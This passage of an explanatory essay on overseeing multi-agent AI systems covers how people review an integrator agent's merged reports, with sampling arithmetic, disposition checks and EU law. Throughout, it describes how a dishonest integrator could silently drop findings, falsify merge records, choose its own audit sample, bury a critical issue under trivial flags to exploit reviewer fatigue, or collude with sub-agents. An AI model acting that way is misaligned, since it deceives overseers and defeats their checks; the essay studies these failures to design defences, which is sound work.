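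The clearest evidence from deployment is older and doesn't involve language models. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. The researchers inferred collusion from prices, without any record of an agreement. Hammond and colleagues judged in 2025 that most research on AI collusion was still speculative or limited to simple settings.

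None of this evidence shows an integrator in ordinary use conspiring with a sub-agent or a reviewer. The OpenAI incident comes closest in one respect, because a central agent emerged without anyone appointing it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that during its active periods, this agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the agents' main message board. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents.

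The incident also weakens the main protection that a central integrator offers against collusion between sub-agents. That protection works only if the sub-agents have no other way to communicate in practice, and OpenAI had intended these agents to have none. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). A company that treats twenty reports as independent because its design has no direct links between the reviewers should check that the running system has none either.

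## Whether humans should review sub-agent outputs, merge decisions or both

When an integrator openly reports disagreements, the manager has something to question but can't tell from the report whether any were left out. Someone at the company has to check the underlying work. Nobody has time to read everything that twenty sub-agents and an integrator produce, so the company must choose what people will read, and any choice leaves some failures unseen.

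### Four objects of review

A person can review the final result, which in the payment example is the one-page recommendation, or the twenty reports as the sub-agents wrote them. They can also review the merge decisions if the integrator keeps a merge record, which lists those decisions and links each part of the page to the reports it is based on. Or they can compare the reports with the merge decisions by taking a finding from a report, looking up what the integrator decided about it, and checking that the page reflects that decision.

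The table shows which failures a careful person could discover in each case:

| Failure | Final result | Reports | Merge decisions | Reports compared with merge decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent's error | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Synthesis loss | No | No | No | Yes |
| Silent override | No | No | Only if the record lists it | Yes |
| A mistake that all the agents share | Rarely | Rarely | No | Rarely |
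| A coordinated false report | No | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| A false merge record | No | No | Only if it contradicts the page | Yes |

The "No" entries under "Reports" are there because someone who reads all twenty reports will learn about the double refund, but not that the integrator dropped it. If that person also decides on the release, customers are safe anyway. But if an engineer reads the reports and a manager reads the page, each may assume that the other knows.

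Reviewing merge decisions covers the point where the integrator has power, but the merge record can't show synthesis loss, because a finding that disappeared without a decision has no entry. The integrator also writes the record, so a reviewer who reads only that is trusting the agent under review.

Comparing the reports, the record and the page covers the most failures, but it does little about shared mistakes and coordinated false reports. If every reviewer overlooked lost connections, all three will agree, so somebody has to check the system itself. An engineer who cuts the network during a test refund could find the double payment in a few minutes, regardless of what is in the reports. Companies should therefore use some of their review time to rerun tests.

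### The case for reading only the result

Some practitioners think people should stop reading what their agents write. Bronsdon (2026) writes in *My Robot Army*, "I don't read code anymore." In his process, one agent makes a change and runs automated tests, and agents from other model families review it. A "team lead" model then verifies their findings, reruns the checks on the final version and decides whether it is ready to merge. Bronsdon sets the task and its limits, and handles the exceptions that need his judgement.

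When agents produce a lot of work, one person may not have time to review every output. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes a company of which he is the only member. His agents made 5,001 commits in two weeks, or about 357 a day. Reading them at five minutes each would take almost 30 hours a day. He talks mainly to orchestrators, which bring him the questions that need a decision.

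There is also some evidence that less human reading does no obvious harm. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level by April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Human review thinned out and automated review took over:

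| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. It probably would have risen somewhat if people had been catching many serious faults that the automated reviewers missed.

That is the best evidence for Bronsdon's position, but it is limited. A reversal happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and his colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. A double refund affecting a few customers a month might not show up in such figures for a long time.

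Bronsdon himself makes an exception for critical infrastructure and code that must not go wrong, which arguably includes a payment system. His method also depends on tests that code either passes or fails, and a written recommendation has no equivalent. The team lead model decides which exceptions to bring him, so he depends on that one model's judgment for everything else. He reduces that risk by using several model families and asking for evidence with every finding, though he acknowledges that different families can make the same mistake.

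### Supervising summaries and conflicts

As a middle position, a person can read summaries and look closer only where something conflicts. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) presents an interface designed for this. The argument for this approach starts from research on robot swarms, which found that the effort of directing k groups by hand grows at least in proportion to k. An orchestrator that supervises the agents relieves the person of most of that effort, and user studies that Zhou cites found that people prefer having one.

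In OrchVis, the user first agrees on goals with the orchestrator, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary for a trip to San Francisco. The system gives each goal conditions that software can check, and a verifier tests the agents' results against them. If the outbound flight overlaps with an evening show, the interface highlights both goals, suggests repairs and pauses only the affected work. Details of how the agents reached a goal stay hidden unless the user opens them.

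The verifier also gives each goal a score:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much preferences count. The score can hide a broken requirement. With λ at 0.2, a plan that meets nine of ten requirements and every preference scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, the same as a plan that meets all ten requirements and half the preferences (1.0 + 0.1). OrchVis therefore needs the separate yes-or-no flag it shows for each goal, because a manager who reads only the scores couldn't tell these two plans apart.

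In the payment review, settling only the conflicts the integrator flags would save the manager a lot of time. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to read one report and look up what became of its findings. All twenty reports would take five hours. If the integrator flags three conflicts and each takes ten minutes to settle, the manager needs only half an hour.

But those thirty minutes cover only what the integrator disclosed. If it lost the finding about the double refund, there is no conflict to flag. OrchVis protects against this better than a system whose orchestrator picks the conflicts, because its verifier checks conditions that the user approved before the run. If the company had listed "no customer can receive the same refund twice" as a requirement, the verifier would look for evidence that it was met. It would still miss faults that nobody had anticipated. When the evidence is text, a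 language model first converts it into a form the verifier can compare, and that step can lose a finding, as any summary can. Zhou presents a design and leaves user testing to future work, so nobody knows yet how well people catch errors with it.

### Showing dissent and the original reports

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue against relying on summaries in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that reviewing outputs alone misses errors, and that keeping a person in the loop is meaningful only if that person "can independently see into the loop". By that standard, a manager should be able to see which agents disagreed and read the original reports.

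Experiments so far give little encouragement that showing people the sub-agent outputs behind a merged result helps them decide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments behind it. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time both when the assessments agreed and when they disagreed.

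When people could see that the two assessments behind the advice agreed, they followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they could see that the assessments disagreed, their decisions didn't change. Showing people the assessments didn't make errors in the advice easier to spot.

Agreement carried no information in that experiment because the researchers designed it that way. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with two AI agents. An answer that both agents gave was usually right, and teams did well to adopt it. Teams were more likely to ignore correct AI answers when the agents disagreed. The value of displaying agreement therefore depends on whether the agents' errors are independent, which a reader usually can't tell. In the payment review, an integrator should leave out "Nineteen of twenty reviewers found no problems", because those nineteen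 reviewed other modules.

Dissent has a weak effect even when people notice it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that, in experiments with panels of AI advisers, a single dissenting opinion reduced the pressure to conform, and people relied less on the majority but did not necessarily decide more accurately. A reader who learns only that somebody disagreed may hesitate, but still can't tell who is right.

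Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, saying what the conflict means for the advice's reliability, and explaining the conflict itself instead of making each side's case. They haven't tested these changes. For the payment page, this would mean replacing "One reviewer dissented" with "The refund reviewer saw two payments after a lost connection, and no other reviewer tested this", so that the manager knows what to check.

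Who writes the explanation also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third a language model's explanation of the answer.

The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the whole article, but people with explanations accepted more of the answers and missed more errors, even though some of the explanations said why an answer was wrong. For complicated answers, the full article may be the safest choice. The articles were short and written for the general public, so technical reports could give different results. Still, the experiment is a good reason to show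 the manager the sub-agent's own words and test output, not only the integrator's reasons for overruling the sub-agent.

### What people do when they have too much to check

People won't necessarily read everything they have access to. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched the agent run, and most looked at its reasoning only if something seemed wrong.

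The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, and they used four shortcuts for it. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the code, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers matched.

The first shortcut is also a risk with merge records. A record is easier to read than the reports, just as a plan is easier to read than code, so people will probably start to assume it is accurate unless someone regularly checks it against the reports. The developers also said that they had to review the whole change again after every correction, because the agent might have altered something else. An integrator that rewrites its page after an objection may likewise drop an earlier finding, so reviewers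 have to compare the whole page with the reports again.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. One of them did read and approve every line for serious work. The study shows what kinds of shortcuts people take but can't show how common they are.

Trusting an agent because one lacks the knowledge to check it is a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. So the manager should read a few reports and note what belongs on the page before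 reading the page itself. This takes no extra time, though people may not enjoy it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced over-reliance but got worse ratings than easier ones.

People who face a long series of requests can also develop approval fatigue and begin to approve them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity identify this as a central weakness of asking a person to approve each action. A similar pattern appeared at the company He and colleagues studied, where the typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. AI-written changes drew slightly more comments than comparable human-written ones, so the cause was probably the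 number of changes rather than indifference to AI's work. Reid and colleagues warn that scrutiny can fade in this way long before a failure reveals the decline.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue could do to safety. A guard program rates the actions of a coding agent and sends the risky ones to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C, and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching one is

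r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C at 25, a reviewer who has handled 45 items catches 60% of dangerous ones, and one who has handled 65 or more catches only 20%. Under this formula, a set of twenty payment reports causes no fatigue, but a manager who gets five such sets in a day would miss four out of five faults in the last third of the reports.

In the simulation with that capacity, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action. When the reviewer was sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer stayed more alert for the ones that mattered. Turan says this result follows from the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to real people, and all the figures come from one set of 125 deliberately hard cases. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not how much review would be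 too much for any actual manager.

A dishonest agent can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In the same simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. An integrator could similarly hide the double refund by flagging forty disagreements about wording ahead of it. The company can defend against this by ranking flagged items by its own list of critical modules instead of using the integrator's order.

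### Checking a random sample

Reading all twenty reports takes five hours and tires people out, while reading only the flagged conflicts depends on the integrator's honesty. A random sample partly avoids both problems. The manager, or software the manager controls, draws five of the twenty reports, and somebody compares them with the merge decisions and the page. At 15 minutes each, this takes an hour and a quarter.

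Suppose the integrator silently overrode two of the twenty reports. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to draw five reports from twenty, and C(18,5) = 8,568 of them contain neither of the two. The probability that the sample includes at least one is

1 − C(18,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 0.45

This is also the chance of finding an override only if the person always recognises one. If they recognise three in four, it drops to about 35%. A larger sample helps, but not cheaply:

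| Reports checked | Time | Chance of including at least one of two overridden reports | Chance if only one report was overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 15 min | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 2 h 30 min | 76% | 50% |
| 14 | 3 h 30 min | 92% | 70% |
| 20 | 5 h | 100% | 100% |

A sample of five is therefore weak protection for any single release, but it is much better for learning how an integrator behaves over time. If the integrator overrides two reports in every release, five checks in each of four releases will include at least one override with probability 1 − 0.55⁴, or about 91%.

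The integrator must not choose the sample. A dishonest one would pick five of the eighteen reports it had handled properly, and the 45% chance of catching a mishandled report would fall to zero. An honest one would also spoil the check, because it would probably pick the reports it considered important and had read most carefully, while a lost finding is likely to be in a report it hardly noticed. People should also draw the sample only after the integrator has submitted the page, because an integrator that knew which five reports they would compare could take care with only those.

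Human reviewers should sample from the sub-agents' reports rather than from the merge record. If the integrating agent leaves out a finding, the merge record has no entry for it, but the report containing it is still as likely to be selected as any other.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rule for when a company can stop checking an integrator that never seems to fail. If skipping review is acceptable when the error rate is below q, the company should first have about 3/q clean checks on that kind of task. For a q of 2%, that is 150 checks. An integrator that mishandles 2% of reports has about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of passing 150 random checks, so passing them all is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 2%. At five checks per release, the company would need thirty releases, and it would have to start again with a new model.

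The same work shows why a company shouldn't rely on a hunch when deciding to stop reviews. Reviewers, apparently language models following prompts, checked drafts for a wrong figure. In one condition, the prompt put the drafts' error rate at 3% when it was really 30%. In 29 of the 40 reviews in this condition, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. With the true rate in the prompt, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure got through. Across all conditions, every reviewer that opened a line exposing the error corrected it.

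Reading a regular sample also keeps managers in practice, even when they find no problems. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research going back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators lose the skills they need to step in when a machine does most of the work. A manager who has read five reports for every release will understand a disputed one much faster than a manager who has read only pages.

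### Stakes and reversibility

How much review a release deserves depends on what a mistake would cost. If reviewing takes time t and prevents a bad outcome with probability p, and the bad outcome would cost time L to put right, the review pays for itself when

t < p × L

Suppose reading all twenty reports would prevent a bad release one time in twenty. The five hours are then worthwhile if a bad release creates more than 100 hours of work. Refunding customers, correcting accounts and answering complaints could easily take that long, but fixing a mistake in an internal help page wouldn't.

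Reversibility matters separately from cost, because a company that can undo a mistake quickly gets a second chance to notice it. The following rules combine the two:

| Situation | Example | What people review |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | New text on an internal help page | The result, and an occasional sampled report |
| Little harm, hard to undo | Deleting old test logs | The reports on what the system will delete |
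| Serious harm, easy to undo | The new payment system for 1% of customers, with a switch back to the old one | Flagged conflicts, and five random reports compared with the merge decisions |
| Serious harm, hard to undo | The new payment system for all customers | Every report on a module that moves money, a random sample of the rest, flagged conflicts, and a rerun of the main tests |

For the last row, suppose six modules move money and the company picks three of the other fourteen at random. People then spend two and a quarter hours comparing nine reports and half an hour on the flagged conflicts. If two overrides are equally likely to be in any of the twenty reports, the nine include at least one about 71% of the time. If either override concerns money, the nine always include it. That seems a better use of just under three hours than a purely random sample, which is as likely to include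 the colour of the buttons as the refund module.

The example also shows that a company can sometimes change its situation. Releasing to 1% of customers first makes most mistakes cheaper and easier to undo, so less review is enough at that stage. (A switch back to the old system doesn't recover money already paid out twice, so the 1% has to be small enough for the company to absorb the loss.)

A simpler rule is for a company to require approval of every action, which is easy to enforce but produces fatigue. The Singapore Consensus lists alternatives, including letting agents ask for help when they are uncertain, reviewing plans before they run and flagging irreversible actions. Letting agents ask for help takes little of people's time, but an integrator that has overlooked a finding isn't uncertain about it, so it won't ask. Irreversible actions are a better trigger for review because software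 can often recognise them without asking the agent. Amazon's Bedrock Agents already lets a person either confirm an action or take back control and change its details before it runs.

Whichever rule a company uses, someone other than the integrator should decide which category a release belongs to before the work starts. Risk ratings are partly a matter of opinion, and an integrator that classifies its own work can find a reasonable-sounding argument for the lighter category. When Turan had three simulated reviewers with different attitudes label 125 actions, their agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.52). The most relaxed reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the most cautious labelled 45 safe. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing the human checkpoints and the agents' permitted behaviour into a specification that separate software enforces, so that compliance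 doesn't depend on the agents restraining themselves. He et al. likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which fits rules that vary with the stakes. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

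Article 14 refers to the system's "operation" and its "output", but doesn't specify whether people should review sub-agents' reports, the decisions that combine them, or both. Its wording can support the argument that merging is part of a multi-agent system's operation, so a person who sees only the final page can't "duly monitor" it or detect anomalies, but also the argument that a clear page and a stop button are enough for a low-risk use.

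For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, the law also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, border and asylum cases. Again, the law doesn't say what they should look at. Two people who read the same merged result would be exposed to the same omissions, so they would probably catch more if at least one worked from the original evidence.

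The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew from experience that agents make mistakes, but still took the shortcuts because they had too much to review.

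None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes employment, education and migration among the listed fields. The duties will probably cover a team of agents that screens job applicants and merges its findings into one ranking, but probably not an internal review of payment software.

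Technical standards could specify what Article 14 leaves open. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others. For now, the provider of such a recruitment system has to decide whether the person who approves the ranking also sees the reports it is based on.

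## How merge decisions can be made checkable

To check a merge, a person needs to compare the page with material that the integrator neither wrote nor chose. A company can provide this material in several ways, some of which need only ordinary software, while others add another AI agent whose work somebody must also check.

### Storing the reports out of reach

The easiest measure is to have each sub-agent send its report to a store that the integrator can read but not change. The software that runs the agents saves every version with its arrival time. It can also compute a hash of each version, a short code that changes if the text is altered, and keep the hashes on a separate system. If the integrator later claims that the refund reviewer found nothing, anyone can open the report and see the double payment.

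Storage costs almost nothing. The twenty reports come to roughly 120 kilobytes of text, and the million tokens of work behind them to about four megabytes. (The full records may contain customers' names or card numbers, so the company has to limit who can read them.)

The store preserves false reports along with true ones, so someone still has to check them. It must also keep the reports that the integrator asked a sub-agent to redo. Otherwise, an integrator could repeat a request until it got a clean report, and only that report would remain. Few systems seem to keep such records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems trace their evidence, concludes that the descriptions it reviewed do not establish that records are tamper-evident, meaning that any later change would show.

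### Linking each claim to its source

The citation agent in Anthropic's research system links sentences to web documents. In the payment review, a link would run from a sentence on the page to a report, and from there to a test result or a line of code. *ASTRA* (2026), a system that analyses technical faults using old support tickets, logs and documentation, pairs claims with evidence while it drafts. A judge agent then flags poorly supported sections and sends follow-up questions to the specialist agents, for a limited number of rounds.

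A claim can come to sound more certain as agents pass it on. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a framework that records whether each claim is supported, its source, the evidence, and how it was passed along. The framework keeps this record separate from the claim's wording, so an agent can rephrase "the ledger may reject duplicates" without dropping its "unconfirmed" label. In five-stage pipelines, this led to fewer unsupported additions than passing plain text.

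Links help to catch invented claims and, for a reader who follows them, softened ones. They don't help with the missing double refund.

Citations can also make weak evidence look strong. In an example from *LaunderBench* (2026), an agent reports that multiple sources date the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204. Every page it found does give that year, but the chain of citations ends at one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Similarly, if five payment reviewers cited the same test log, a sentence with five links would rest on one test. Software can follow the links back and count the separate origins, but only if every agent along the way recorded its sources. Existing evaluations mostly test whether the cited sources support the answer, which wouldn't expose this problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark that covers the complete chain.

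### The disposition check

Unlike a merge record, a disposition list can expose a lost finding, because it starts from the reports. It needs an entry for every finding in the store, so the integrator doesn't control which findings need one. The integrator must mark each finding as kept, altered or rejected, and give a reason for altering or rejecting it.

A program can check the list only if the sub-agents number their findings and mark the ones they consider blocking. A finding counts as "kept" if its exact words appear on the page, and as "altered" if it is reworded or combined with other findings into one sentence.

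```
for each finding f in the stored reports:
    if the list has no entry for f:
        flag f as "unaccounted for"
    if the entry is "kept" and the page lacks the exact words of f:
        flag f
    if the entry is "altered" and the page lacks the sentence it names:
        flag f
    if the entry is "altered" or "rejected":
        if it gives no reason: flag f
        if the sub-agent marked f as blocking: send f to a person
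for each sentence s on the page:
    if no entry names s and the integrator has not labelled s
    as its own conclusion: flag s as "no source"
if there is any flag: stop the release
```

Suppose module 7 handles refunds. Its reviewer reports finding 7.1, "A retry after a lost connection can pay a customer twice", and marks it as blocking. The reports on the other nineteen modules contain one finding each, "No problems found". The page reads, "All twenty modules reviewed. No blocking issues. Recommended for release." The integrator's list has nineteen entries, each marked as altered, with the sentence "No blocking issues" named and "combined" given as the reason. The integrator has labelled the other two sentences as its own conclusions.

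The program passes the first six findings, flags 7.1 as unaccounted for because it has no entry, and passes the other thirteen. Every sentence on the page has an entry or a label, so the flag on 7.1 is the only one. That flag stops the release and shows the manager which finding is missing, and the check requires no understanding of refunds.

The integrator now has to add an entry. If it copies the warning onto the page word for word, the check passes and the manager can read the warning. But the integrator could also mark 7.1 as altered and name "No blocking issues" as the sentence that covers it, or reject it as "too rare to matter". The program would accept either entry as complete but still send it to a person, because the reviewer marked the finding as blocking. Anyone who sees "can pay a customer twice" next to "No blocking issues" will notice within seconds that the second phrase doesn't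 mention the double payment. "Too rare to matter" takes longer to judge, because somebody has to ask how rare the problem is and how the integrator knows.

| A program can verify that | Somebody has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| every numbered finding has an entry | the report contains everything it should |
| a kept finding is on the page word for word | a reader will notice it there |
| an altered finding names a real sentence | that sentence still means the same |
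| a rejected finding has a reason | the reason is good |

A company can let software check slightly more of the integrator's decisions by requiring each reason for a rejection to name a test. If the integrator rejects 7.1 because the ledger refuses duplicate payments, software can rerun the ledger's test to confirm this. An engineer still has to know that the company switches this protection off during maintenance.

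*Uncovering Systematic Blind Spots in Graph Database Testing* (2026) applies a similar discipline to possible bugs in databases. Sub-agents investigate each bug report, for instance by shrinking the failing example to the smallest version that still fails. A coordinator audits their output and reruns them if necessary. The system classifies each report as a known issue, a new bug or a false positive, but only once the evidence meets the criteria for that category.

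The check takes little work, since the integrator writes twenty short entries and the program needs no language model. But it covers only numbered findings. If the refund reviewer mentions the double payment in a paragraph without numbering it, the program will miss it. A language model could extract findings from free text, but it might overlook some, and the check would then cover only those it extracted. The person who reads the disputed entries also depends on the sub-agents to mark the right findings as blocking.

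### Dissent the integrator can't reword

Software can also copy from the store every blocking finding that the integrator altered or rejected, and add it to the end of the page. The copied text should include the test result behind the finding. The integrator still writes the recommendation, but it can't soften the objection. In the example, this adds one sentence. Copying works badly if reviewers mark everything as blocking, so the company could track how often each reviewer's blocking findings turn out to be right.

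Each sub-agent could also check whether the page represents its report correctly. With a 500-token page and a 1,500-token report, twenty checks take about 40,000 tokens, or 4% of the original work. Two of the medical systems in the audit by Zhu, Gu and colleagues did something similar by letting the doctor agents object to a draft synthesis. There seems to be no published test of how many omissions this catches, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

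How the company words the question probably matters. An agent asked "Does this page represent your findings fairly?" can simply agree. If it must instead quote the sentence on the page that states its finding, the refund reviewer will have nothing to quote, and a program can confirm that any quoted sentence is really there. The answers should go straight to the manager, because an integrator that collects them could drop one. Even then, a sub-agent that knows only its own module may keep insisting on a finding that the integrator rightly rejected after reading the ledger's code, and a sub-agent colluding with the integrator will confirm whatever is on the page.

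### A second integrator

The company can have a second integrator, on another developer's model, read the same stored reports and write its own page. Suppose each integrator loses any given finding 10% of the time. If the losses are independent, both lose the same finding 1% of the time. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier for errors and misses yields

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

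A second integrator then cuts the risk from 10% to 5.5%, which is useful, but the risk would fall to 1% if the two were independent. It is an open question how strongly current models from different developers are correlated on findings buried in long reports.

The second integrator has to read another 30,000 tokens, and somebody then has to compare the two pages. If a third model merges them, it becomes a new integrator with all the powers of the old one. Showing the manager every problem that appears on either page is safer, but it produces more false alarms. Neither integrator can catch a fault that no sub-agent reported.

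### Judging the point where agents disagree

When five agents review the same module and reach different verdicts, the integrator has to choose between them, and a person can check that choice only by finding where the agents' arguments diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* presented AgentAuditor, a system that looks for that point, in February 2026.

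One system cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and arranges them in a tree. Steps that mean roughly the same thing share a place in the tree, which splits wherever the next steps differ. At each split, an auditor model receives the shared steps before it and the first few steps of each branch. The auditor picks the better-supported branch, checking such things as whether the facts and arithmetic are right and whether an assumption has any basis. Because one early mistake could throw away the correct answer, the system can keep several branches open and decide between them at the end.

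In one published example, a word problem about pizzas, some agents mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes, and others counted a person called Kate who wasn't in the problem. Mistakes like these can go unnoticed in a page of fluent reasoning, but they are easier to spot next to a branch that doesn't make them.

A model that judges between branches may simply side with the majority. To counter this, the researchers trained the auditor on branch points from problems with known answers. They included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so the auditor could not reliably choose correctly by counting supporters.

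Over four kinds of agent team and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than majority voting. A language model that judged the agents' complete reasoning did about half a point worse than voting. The researchers also separated the questions where the majority was right from those where only a minority was, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and AMC (competition level):

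| | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model as judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Any method other than voting pays for the minorities it rescues with correct majorities that it overturns. Let m be the share of questions where only a minority is right, among all questions that at least some agents get right. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor beats voting if

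0.654m > 0.027(1 − m)

which holds once m is above 4%. For the model judge the same calculation gives 61%, so on these problems it would beat voting only if correct minorities were more common than correct majorities. On AMC the thresholds are about 9% and 19%. An integrator that "uses its judgement" can therefore easily do worse than a count of votes, and how it examines the disagreement makes much of the difference.

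AgentAuditor was also cheaper than the judge, at 973 tokens per question against 1,762, because it reads only the passages around the branches.

The tests used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and the gain shrank as the models improved. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest. The method can't help if all the agents make the same mistake. It also needs each agent's full reasoning, which an integrator usually doesn't get, and it has no use when twenty reviewers examine twenty different modules.

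For oversight, the accuracy gain may matter less than the reduction in what people have to check. If five reviews of the refund module disagree about whether the ledger treats a retry as a new payment, an engineer can settle that one question without reading all five reports. The researchers didn't test whether people make better decisions this way.

### Reviewers with a veto

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a dissenting agent can stop the work, whereas in the arrangements so far it can at most bring its objection to a person. Their company, Isotopes AI, uses more than fifty specialised agents for financial analysis. Before the work begins, a planner writes the criteria for an acceptable result, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code. No agent can approve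 its own work. Critics on models from other providers compare the results with the criteria, and any one of them can send the work back.

Setting the criteria in advance is valuable for merging in particular, because the integrator can't decide afterwards that one of them was unimportant.

The paper covers 522 sessions with real users. In 130 of them the work passed at the first attempt, and in the other 392 it needed correction:

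| Stage | Sessions that reached it | Resolved there |
|---|---|---|
| Code and chart critics | 392 | 344 |
| Critic of the final output | 48 | 7 |
| User | 41 | (rejected by the user) |

The code critic accounts for 337 of the 344, which is 86% of the 392 sessions that needed correction. Users rejected 7.9% of all results, so Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.1%. In their abstract, they also report intercepting over 90% of errors, but the critics resolved 351 of the 392 sessions, or 89.5%.

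Both figures depend on what counts as an error. If a critic rejected good work, the session counts as an error caught, and the researchers could not measure how often that happened. A session counts as a success even if the user accepted a wrong result without noticing. The data show that critics sent back a great deal of work before users saw it, but are much less clear about how much of that work was wrong.

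The critic that checks the final output has the job most like checking an integrator's page, and it resolved only 7 of 48 sessions. It received only the cases that the other critics had let through, so its cases were harder. Still, a missing invoice number is easy to detect in a program's output, whereas many of the results that users rejected were correct answers to a misunderstood request. A critic that sees only the request and the result may be unable to detect the misunderstanding.

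One task was to match nine invoices to an expense report with a $40 discrepancy. The team was right in 18 of 20 attempts and a single agent in 6 of 10, though the single agent was equally confident in all ten. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large in the team's favour would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. Five is a small sample, but the result doesn't support relying on the integrator to check its own work.

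In the 392 sessions that needed correction, the extra rounds used 38.6% of the computing credits and 21.8% of the processing time. A log keeps the history of rejections, but the managing agents receive only the approved version. In 109 sessions the work took at least six extra rounds, and an integrator would treat that result like one that passed the first time. The system could easily attach the number of attempts to each result.

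### Tests for merged code

Unlike merged prose, merged code can be run, which catches edits that each work alone but fail together. For the payment system, software could repeat the lost-connection test on every merged version. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify software quickly, while legal work, for instance, needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. A written recommendation on a release is closer to legal work, but many of the facts behind it can be tested.

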